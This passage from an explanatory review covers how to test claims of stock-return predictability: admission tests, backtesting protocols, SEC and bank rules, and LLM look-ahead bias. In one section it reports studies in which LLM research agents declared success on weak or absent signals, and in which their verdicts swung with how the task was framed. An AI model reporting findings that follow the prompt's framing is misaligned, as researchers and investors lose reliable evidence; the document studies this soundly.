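The middle row looks safe in the first simulation partly because trading costs made useless rules lose money on average. The second simulation had no trading costs, and there the shared budget was necessary.

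To measure how many good rules Promote misses, Benhamou and colleagues added a gain to one rule's returns and ran 1,500 simulations for each size of gain.

| Added return per year, before costs | Share of runs that promoted the rule | Median trading day of promotion |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | 0% | – |
| 9.6% | 7.7% | 2,568 |
| 14.4% | 70.1% | 2,327 |
| 19.2% | 99.3% | 1,743 |
| 28.8% | 100% | 1,049 |

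A rule that earned 14.4% a year would typically have taken more than nine years to detect. Applying the same threshold once, on the last day, detected it in 67.1% of runs, so daily monitoring did not reduce detection by that comparison. But both methods used the same betting capital. An ordinary test on the last day, with a Bonferroni correction for 24 rules, would probably have detected the rule more often.

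Promote accepted none of the 24 rules on the real returns. The highest capital any rule reached was 1.93, against a threshold of 480. The repeated ordinary test accepted one rule in January 2016, a reversed January effect in industry portfolios. That rule lost 0.90% a year over the full period. Only two of the 24 rules had a positive average return after costs, so the result doesn't show whether Promote would have accepted a good one.

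A promotion is evidence that a rule had an edge at some point since registration, but the edge may be gone by the time anyone trades on it. Benhamou and colleagues suggest that permission to trade should expire, and that each renewal should use new returns and a new share of the budget.

### Planting a known signal

Nobody knows which real strategies work, so researchers evaluate an admission test on simulated data, some with a planted signal and some without, and count the test's right and wrong decisions.

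Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, evaluated agents that judge their own work. Each agent received 700 months of simulated returns and eight candidate predictors, at most one of which actually predicted returns. It could run up to 40 steps of code and model tests before reporting whether its model would beat the historical mean. Liu compared the agents with an ordinary regression test that used Holm's correction for nine candidates.

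Liu then added a sentence instructing the agents to report success only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, counting every model they had tried. The table shows how often each agent reported success in 110 samples with no signal and in 80 where the real predictor explained 1% of the variation in returns.

| Judge | No signal | Signal | No signal, with the 5% instruction | Signal, with the 5% instruction |
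|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 74% | 3% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 59% | 0% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 71% | 1% | 15% |
| Regression test with Holm's correction | 8% | 56% | – | – |

The agents found more real signals than the regression test mainly because they accepted weaker evidence. When Liu loosened the regression test until it made as many false reports as each agent, none of these three was clearly better at finding the signal. The design favours the regression test, which examines the true predictor directly, so agents might do better on more complicated patterns.

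The agents' standards also changed with the wording of the task, so their verdicts have no fixed error rate. In a separate experiment, Liu told the agents either that earlier research pointed to a genuine signal or that prediction was very unlikely to work. On identical data, Terra reported success in 87% of samples after the first statement and 34% after the second.

Qu and colleagues let the agent propose factors, but a fixed program that the agent can't change evaluates them. The program bets on each factor using only returns from after the factor was submitted. It limits the false discovery rate with a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg method for e-values. Qu and colleagues compared the program with three less strict evaluation methods modelled on common practice. The factors were proposed by a simple script, an algorithm that favoured recently successful types of factor, or a language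 model.

In simulated data with planted signals, the fixed program accepted no useless factors, while the looser judges accepted 0.26 to 0.85 useless factors per submission, regardless of the proposer. On ten years of Chinese stock data, with a language model proposing factors, the fixed program accepted about 12 factors per run that later performed too weakly to cover trading costs, compared with 37 to 78 for the looser judges.

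The test took about 500 trading days to accept a good factor. This is much faster than Promote, probably because each day's score measures how well a factor ranked 500 stocks, which is less noisy than one portfolio's profit. But the score ignores trading costs. The factors that passed fastest were based on short-term reversals, which weren't profitable after costs, and the resulting portfolio had a lower Sharpe ratio than one built without the test.

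A test can also look reliable simply because it rejects almost everything. To check for this, Zheng added a control to the planted-signal experiment described earlier. The control took the strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio and accepted it at random, as often as the four checks accepted any strategy. With moderately weak signals (a typical t-statistic of 1.44), 20% of the control's choices were false, compared with none of the choices that passed the four checks. With the weakest signals, all of the control's choices were false, but there were only about seven, and this was bad luck because random rejection doesn't change the expected share of false choices.

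*Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026) shows that a search can also meet its own acceptance threshold without forecasting any better. Gençay used language models to run 53 searches of up to 100 strategies each. Of the 37 that had to pass a threshold based on the number and spread of their own trials, 36 reported finding nothing. The 16 searches without a threshold all reported a strategy. On later data, the 95% range for the Sharpe ratio included zero in every case. Most of those later periods lasted only four years, which gives an annual Sharpe ratio a standard error of about 0.5. That is too large to tell whether the threshold had rejected a modestly good strategy.

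### What a language model remembers

The guarantees behind Promote and the fixed judge assume that the agent knows nothing about the returns that follow registration. A live search meets this condition, but a backtest run by a language model may not.

A language model learns from text up to a training cutoff date, including news about what markets did. A model asked to trade as if it were March 2020 may have read that share prices collapsed and then recovered. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, call this parametric look-ahead bias, because the future information is stored in the model's parameters. A perfect check of the data the model receives would catch leakage in the features but not this bias.

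*DatedGPT* (2026) measures how training on later text affects trading results by comparing models trained only on text from before the test dates with versions also trained on later text. The models rated the sentiment of text about companies, and these ratings determined the trades in a long-short portfolio. Training on later text raised the Sharpe ratio from 3.20 to 3.65 for one model and from 0.86 to 1.46 for another, but a third family of models showed no such gain.

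*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) measures models' memory of past stock moves more directly. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how individual US stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the true moves, and it got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always giving the more common answer. For periods after its training cutoff, the correlation fell to 0.25, with a 95% range from −0.05 to 0.55. The 2022 correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.06 for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model.

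A model's memory of past markets doesn't always improve its trading. Wang ran each backtest with the real company names and dates, then again with both hidden. Showing the names and dates did not improve GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts, and it mainly led the trading agents to hold more stock. Wang warns that an agent given a different task might use its memory.

The simplest remedy is to test only on dates after the model's training cutoff. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) measures how strongly Llama 3.3 recalls an outcome. This measure drops sharply in the year after the model's December 2023 cutoff, and from then on recall has no detectable effect on the forecasts. But this approach leaves little data to test on. By November, a model whose training ended in January 2026 had only about ten months of later data, and over ten months a strategy needs an annualized Sharpe ratio of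 about 2.2 to reach a t-statistic of 2.

In a live test, the model trades before anyone knows the outcome, so future information cannot leak into the test. But evidence builds up slowly, and nobody can rerun the test or enter a newer model for days that have passed. *DatedGPT* trains separate models, each on text up to a different date, which allows testing over a long history without leakage. However, each model has to be trained from scratch, on about 100 billion words or word fragments, far fewer than the leading models see.

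Li, Wang and Ma instead keep the original model and change how its output words are selected. They prompt it to recall the outcome, then give less weight to the words that this prompt favours. They tested five small models on backtests for 2010 to 2020, and the average cut in returns for a single model was as much as 67%. A cut this large shows that the backtests were unreliable, but the remaining returns may still depend on memorised outcomes.

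### Random stocks as a control

Training a large language model on noise is impractical, but a researcher can replace its choices with random ones and keep everything else the same. Wang did this for 91 backtests, in which six models traded 56 large US stocks in 2020, 2022 and 2026. Wang replaced the stock in every purchase and sale with a random one from the same sector on the same day, and repeated this 1,000 times.

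On average, the models ranked at the 54th percentile of these random versions, where a trader without skill would rank at the 50th. Seven of the 91 runs were above the 95th percentile and six were below the 5th, while chance alone would put four or five in each group. No run had a significant alpha. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, so one good run is weak evidence of a model's skill.

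Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, applied a similar control to signals recorded live. Between February and November 2026, Zhang collected daily calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US stocks. One set of rules was to buy a stock when a combination of the three models' calls favoured it and to sell when DeepSeek's call was to sell. Zhang calculated the trades from the recorded calls, so the results don't come from trading real money.

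The rules produced 72 purchases, and the invested money had an alpha of 51% a year against the Nasdaq-100 index, with a t-statistic of 2.00. To test the choice of stocks, Zhang built 2,000 random portfolios by replacing each of the 17 stocks with a randomly chosen one from the list, keeping the date, size and selling time of every purchase. The random portfolios had a median alpha of 12%, probably because the list consists of successful large companies that Zhang had picked, some of them during the test. Only 1% of the random portfolios matched the real one.

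The result depended on how Zhang drew the random stocks. The real portfolio bought some stocks repeatedly, and Zhang preserved that concentration by replacing all purchases of one stock with the same random stock. When Zhang instead drew a new stock for every purchase, the random portfolios were more diversified and their alphas varied less. The alpha that only 5% of the random portfolios exceeded fell from 40% to 32%, and the p-value fell from 0.010 to 0.001, so the same trades looked more impressive.

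Even the p-value of 0.010 is too low, because Zhang developed the rules on the same data and tried at least eight versions. A Bonferroni correction for eight versions would raise it to 0.08. Almost all the profit came from two chipmakers, Micron and AMD, and without them the alpha was −8% a year. For the 22 purchases after Zhang settled on the final rules in July, the alpha was 20%, compared with a median of −1% for random stocks, and the p-value was 0.28.

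The stock fell over roughly the next month after 58.5% of the 53 sales, compared with 51.4% expected from selling a random stock on the same dates. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.16).

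## What should a claim to predict returns have to show?

No general standard exists for claims to predict returns. Researchers have published checklists and scoring methods, but nobody has to follow them. In the United States, investment advisers must follow a rule on advertising backtested results, and bank regulators publish guidance on testing models but don't enforce it. None of these includes a comparison with a model trained on noise.

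### The Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz protocol

Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz (2018), in *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning*, present a stock strategy that looks excellent even though it only buys companies with S as the third letter of their ticker symbol and shorts those with U. It earned an alpha of nearly 6% a year between 1963 and 2015, did better in 1989–2015 than in 1963–1988, gained almost 50% during the financial crisis and replaced less than 10% of its holdings a year.

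Ticker letters are in effect noise features that hardly ever change, and the search covered thousands of letter combinations. If it had covered 3,000 independent ones, about 150 would have had t-statistics beyond 1.96 by chance in the first half of the data, and about four of those would have passed again, in the same direction, in the second half. Someone who sees both halves can therefore easily find such an example. A researcher who picked one strategy using only the first half would have had a 2.5% chance of seeing it pass again.

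The protocol has seven parts.

| Part | What the researcher has to answer |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Did an economic reason for the model exist before the research began? |
| Multiple testing | Is there a record of every model and variable tried, including the failures? |
| Data | Did the researcher choose the sample, the transformations and the treatment of extreme values in advance? |
| Cross-validation | Did anyone revise the model after seeing the out-of-sample results? Do the results allow for trading costs? |
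| Model dynamics | Could the relationship change, or other investors crowd into the trade? |
| Complexity | Is this the simplest practical model, and can anyone interpret its forecasts? |
| Research culture | Do managers reward good research, or only winning backtests? |

A correction for multiple testing has to count the tests a researcher could have run as well as those they ran. A researcher who starts with 20 variables and tries the products of two pairs must count all 190 possible pairs. One who plans to test 20 variables but stops when the first one works must still count 20 tests. Otherwise the same variable would pass or fail depending on its place in the list. But the correction then depends on what the researcher intended to do, which a reader can't check without a plan written in advance.

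Arnott and colleagues compare the protocol to a pilot's checklist before take-off. They don't test whether researchers who follow it produce fewer false findings.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

In April 2026, López de Prado and colleagues proposed a standard for reporting each Sharpe ratio with its statistical significance, the power of the test and a correction for the number of strategies tried. They also derived a formula for the uncertainty of a Sharpe ratio when returns have extreme values and are correlated from one period to the next.

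*Equity Strategy Backtesting* describes the MinervaScore, which grades this kind of evidence from 0 to 100. A strategy scores 80 or more only if it passes all five checks: the four measures listed earlier and a test of whether the evidence comes from just one type of market. In simulations, the score ranked a strategy with a real advantage above a useless one 98.9% of the time, compared with 98.8% for the deflated Sharpe ratio alone, so the other four checks hardly improved the ranking.

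The company behind the score, Minerva, also runs the searches that produce the strategies. Its researchers warn that a score is trustworthy only if the search didn't optimize for it. A user who kept revising a strategy until it scored 80 would break that condition.

These proposals need a clear definition of a trial. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026), a review of backtests of AI trading agents, counts each option the researcher could have selected as a trial. For example, four prompts and three memory settings make 12 configurations, and running each five times makes 60 results. A researcher who compares configurations by their average over the five runs has 12 trials to count, or 60 if they report the best single run. The log should also include failed candidates, revisions made after seeing returns and decisions to stop.

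### Preregistration

Researchers who preregister a study publish or lock their plan before they see the results. This is rare in finance, but some recent papers have tried it. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* separates strategies fixed in advance from those explored later. Strategies fixed in advance had to beat the best result expected from the trials recorded by then. Those explored later had to beat a higher threshold that also counted the exploratory trials.

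*Verify Claims, Not Scores* froze its plan with a digital fingerprint, as Promote does with trading rules, and issued a corrected plan with a new fingerprint after finding an error in the specification. It also registered rules for choosing assets in two larger tests that it never ran, so anyone who runs them later can't pick the assets with hindsight. One test would add an asset only after its launch and once it traded heavily enough, and the other would include companies that later left the stock exchange.

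Preregistering a strategy is less useful if the returns already exist, because a researcher who knows that technology shares soared in the 2010s can register a strategy that favours them. For this reason, Arnott and colleagues argue that live trading is the only true out-of-sample test. Even newly digitised company accounts from the 1920s don't fully solve the problem, because researchers know how that period turned out. The Promote procedure avoids the problem by counting only returns after registration.

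### Journals' code policies

Some leading finance journals, including the *Journal of Finance*, require authors of accepted papers to share their code. This lets readers catch mistakes that referees miss, such as the portfolio error in the mutual fund study.

A written description is often too vague to replace the code. The futures paper that David criticised used "5 minute mid-prices", which could mean a snapshot every five minutes or a five-minute average. Its 25,000 periods covered about 260 days, which is about eight hours a day, but these futures trade for more than 20. The paper didn't specify which eight hours it used or explain the choice, so nobody could repeat the experiment.

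Shared code usually contains only the final pipeline, so a reader can rerun that pipeline on noise but can't tell how many earlier versions the authors deleted.

### The US rule on advertising backtests

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a marketing rule in December 2020 that regulates how investment advisers advertise. It applies to advisers who are registered with the SEC or required to be. There were 15,555 of them in September 2023, according to the SEC's *Supporting Statement Rule 206(4)-1*.

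The rule treats a backtest as hypothetical performance, meaning results that none of the adviser's portfolios actually achieved. An adviser who advertises such results has to meet three conditions:

- The adviser must have written policies to ensure that the results are relevant to the audience's likely finances and goals. Troutman (2022), a law firm, suggests that advisers could sort investors by wealth, experience or legal category.
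- The advertisement must explain the criteria and assumptions behind the results.
- It must explain the risks and limits of relying on them. For private fund investors, an offer to provide this information promptly is enough.

Any results shown before fees must appear alongside results after fees. The conditions on hypothetical performance don't cover a backtest an investor asked for unprompted, or one shown to a private fund investor in a one-on-one meeting.

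The SEC enforces the rule. BCLP's *SEC enforcement sweep regarding hypothetical performance* reports that nine advisers each paid between $50,000 and $175,000 for showing hypothetical results to the general public on their websites without the required policies.

The SEC's *Investment Adviser Marketing* (2021) describes earlier cases that concerned the backtests themselves. In 1996 the SEC acted against Leeb Investment Advisers over a market-timing backtest because the program had changed during the period tested and some of the trading strategies hadn't been available at the start. In 2000 it told another adviser that labelling results "hypothetical" did not fully convey their limits.

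The text of the rule stayed the same in 2025 and 2026, but the SEC's staff relaxed how they apply it, in answers that have no legal force. Since March 2025, under the SEC's *Marketing Compliance* (2026), staff won't recommend action against an adviser who shows a Sharpe ratio calculated before fees, as long as it is clearly labeled and the advertisement shows the whole portfolio's returns before and after fees at least as prominently. A fee of 1% a year would lower the running example's Sharpe ratio from 0.60 to 0.50. In January 2026, staff also gave advisers more freedom in how they show the effect of a fee that is about to rise.

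The SEC also plans to propose changes to the records advisers must keep, according to K&L Gates' *The SEC's New Rulemaking Agenda* (2026). The law firm expects those changes to concern electronic communications.

None of the conditions on hypothetical performance mentions the number of strategies tried. An adviser could test 20 settings, advertise the best and explain its assumptions accurately without revealing the other 19. The rule's general ban on misleading statements might cover this, depending on the facts of the case.

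### Bank guidance on models

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. Under the Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, banks can test a model on data left out of the fitting, including data from a different period. They can also compare it with other models and check its forecasts against what happened. The regulators also want the model challenged by knowledgeable people who are independent enough to be objective.

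Banks don't have to use any of these tests. The regulators will not criticise a bank for departing from the guidance, though they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to matter most for banks with over $30 billion in assets.

The guidance also doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents, so a bank that uses an agent to search for trading strategies must rely on its own controls. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three regulators, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that it plans to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI.

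### Final samples and gaps between dates

Researchers who follow these standards usually use one of two designs. The first is a holdout, a stretch of data that nobody uses until the model is finished. The second is cross-validation, in which the researcher divides the data into blocks, or folds, and tests a model on each fold after training it on the others.

*The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (2026) describes a trade-off between having plenty of training data, testing on most of the history, and using models that learn only from the past. No design provides all three. The table shows what several designs give up with 240 monthly observations.

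| Design | Months of training data per model | Months tested | Trains on later data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final sample of 48 months | 192 | 48 | No |
| Walk-forward, growing window, refitted yearly | 120 to 228 | 120 | No |
| Walk-forward, fixed window | 120 | 120 | No |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 192 | 240 | In four folds out of five |

Cross-validation needs gaps between training and test dates if the forecasts cover more than one month. Suppose a model forecasts the return over the next 12 months, one of its features is the return over the past 12 months, and the test fold covers forecasts made in months 97 to 144.

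1. The test outcomes run from month 98 to month 156. Forecasts made in months 86 to 96 and 145 to 155 have outcomes that overlap with these, so the researcher removes those 22 months from the training data. This is called purging.
2. In months 156 to 167, the feature still contains at least one return from the test outcomes. The researcher removes these 12 months too, which is called an embargo.
3. The model trains on the remaining 158 months, compared with 192 without gaps.

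A gap between the training and test periods removes overlap between their dates, but slow-moving features remain correlated across it. A feature with a monthly autocorrelation of 0.98 has a correlation of 0.78 with its own value 12 months earlier, so the training data still resemble the test data.

Walk-forward tests also need gaps, but only before each test window. *AlgoXpert Alpha Research Framework* (2026) keeps the gap length fixed so that nobody can adjust it to improve the results. A strategy must pass in most test windows, with no disastrous loss in any, before the researcher uses the final sample.

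A more elaborate version, combinatorial purged cross-validation, tests several blocks at a time. Testing six blocks two at a time gives 15 possible splits. Each block is tested in five of them, so the researcher gets five complete test histories instead of one and can see how much the result varies.

The main comparison of these designs, a 2024 study by Arian and colleagues, used simulated markets. According to *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025), combinatorial purged cross-validation limited overfitting best, but walk-forward testing remains the industry standard because it resembles real trading. Arian and colleagues judged the designs by the probability of backtest overfitting and the deflated Sharpe ratio, which don't directly measure how often a useless strategy passes.

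In Nikolopoulos's simulated searches, described earlier, the best of 1,000 useless strategies always passed on the data used to choose it but passed only about 5% of the time on later data.

Gaps don't protect against this kind of selection. If the pipeline in the running example chose the best of its 20 settings by their cross-validation scores, the winner would pass an uncorrected one-sided 5% test 64% of the time even if every setting were useless. Testing the winner on a final sample keeps the rate at 5%, but only for the first test. A researcher who revises the model after a failure and tests it on the same sample again is using that sample to choose the model.

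A short final sample also has low power. With 48 months, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 has about a 26% chance of passing the same test, so failing would be weak evidence that the strategy doesn't work.

### The cost of strict thresholds

Critics object that strict standards reject real but weak predictors. The proposed t-statistic threshold of 3.0 can reject many of them. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas over 20 years, and every real predictor has a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

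| Share of ideas that are real | Threshold for t | Real ideas found | Useless ideas accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.96 | 183 | 35 |
| 30% | 3.0 | 67 | 2 |
| 2% | 1.96 | 12 | 49 |
| 2% | 3.0 | 4 | 3 |

If 30% of the ideas are real, the stricter threshold gives up 116 good ideas to avoid 33 bad ones, which is hard to justify unless bad ideas are very harmful. If only 2% are real, it gives up 8 good ideas to avoid 46 bad ones. The objection is therefore strongest for ideas from economic theory and weakest for features that a computer generates in bulk.

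Arnott and colleagues accept part of the objection. They write that anyone could eliminate false positives by rejecting every strategy, and that the aim is to limit them without missing too many good strategies. But they point out that the two errors harm different people. If a fund sells a useless strategy, the manager collects fees until the flaw becomes obvious, while investors bear the losses.

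Testing weak predictors together is better than lowering the threshold for each one. Suppose ten signals each have a true Sharpe ratio of 0.2, and their returns are equally volatile and uncorrelated. Over 20 years, each has an expected t-statistic of only 0.9, so almost all would fail. An equal mix of the ten has a Sharpe ratio of 0.63 and an expected t-statistic of 2.8. The researcher has to fix the signs and weights in advance, because otherwise the mix would have the large bias that Novy-Marx found. A noise benchmark that covers the whole pipeline also tests the combined forecast, so no single feature has to pass alone.

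### What to report

The table combines what existing standards ask for with the noise benchmarks that they omit.

| What to report | Reason | Who already asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Every trial the researcher could have selected, with failures, revisions and decisions to stop | The best of 20 useless settings has an average Sharpe ratio of 0.42 | The Arnott protocol and the Sharpe ratio proposals, but not the marketing rule or the bank guidance |
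| The type of noise, how persistent it is, and which steps each noise run repeated | The running example's p-value is 0.07 against independent noise and about 0.13 against slow noise | None of these standards |
| The number of noise runs, the spread of their scores and the share that matched the real score | A model can beat the average noise run and still do worse than nearly half of them | None of these standards |
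| Accuracy compared with the historical mean | A model can beat its noise-trained copies and still forecast worse than the mean | None directly. The protocol compares complex models with linear regression, and the bank guidance suggests comparisons with other models |
| Returns after trading costs, and how often the holdings change | Replacing 90% of holdings every month can cost 7.8% a year | The protocol. The marketing rule requires results after fees |
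| Code, a precise description of the data and the name of the backtesting program | Readers can find errors, rerun the pipeline on noise and check for faults in the software | Some journals require code |

The two entries that no standard requires would take only a few lines. For the running example, the researcher could write that each of 999 runs replaced every feature with independent uniform numbers and repeated the search over all 20 settings. Across runs, the best Sharpe ratio averaged 0.42, with a standard deviation of 0.12, and reached 0.60 in 69 runs.
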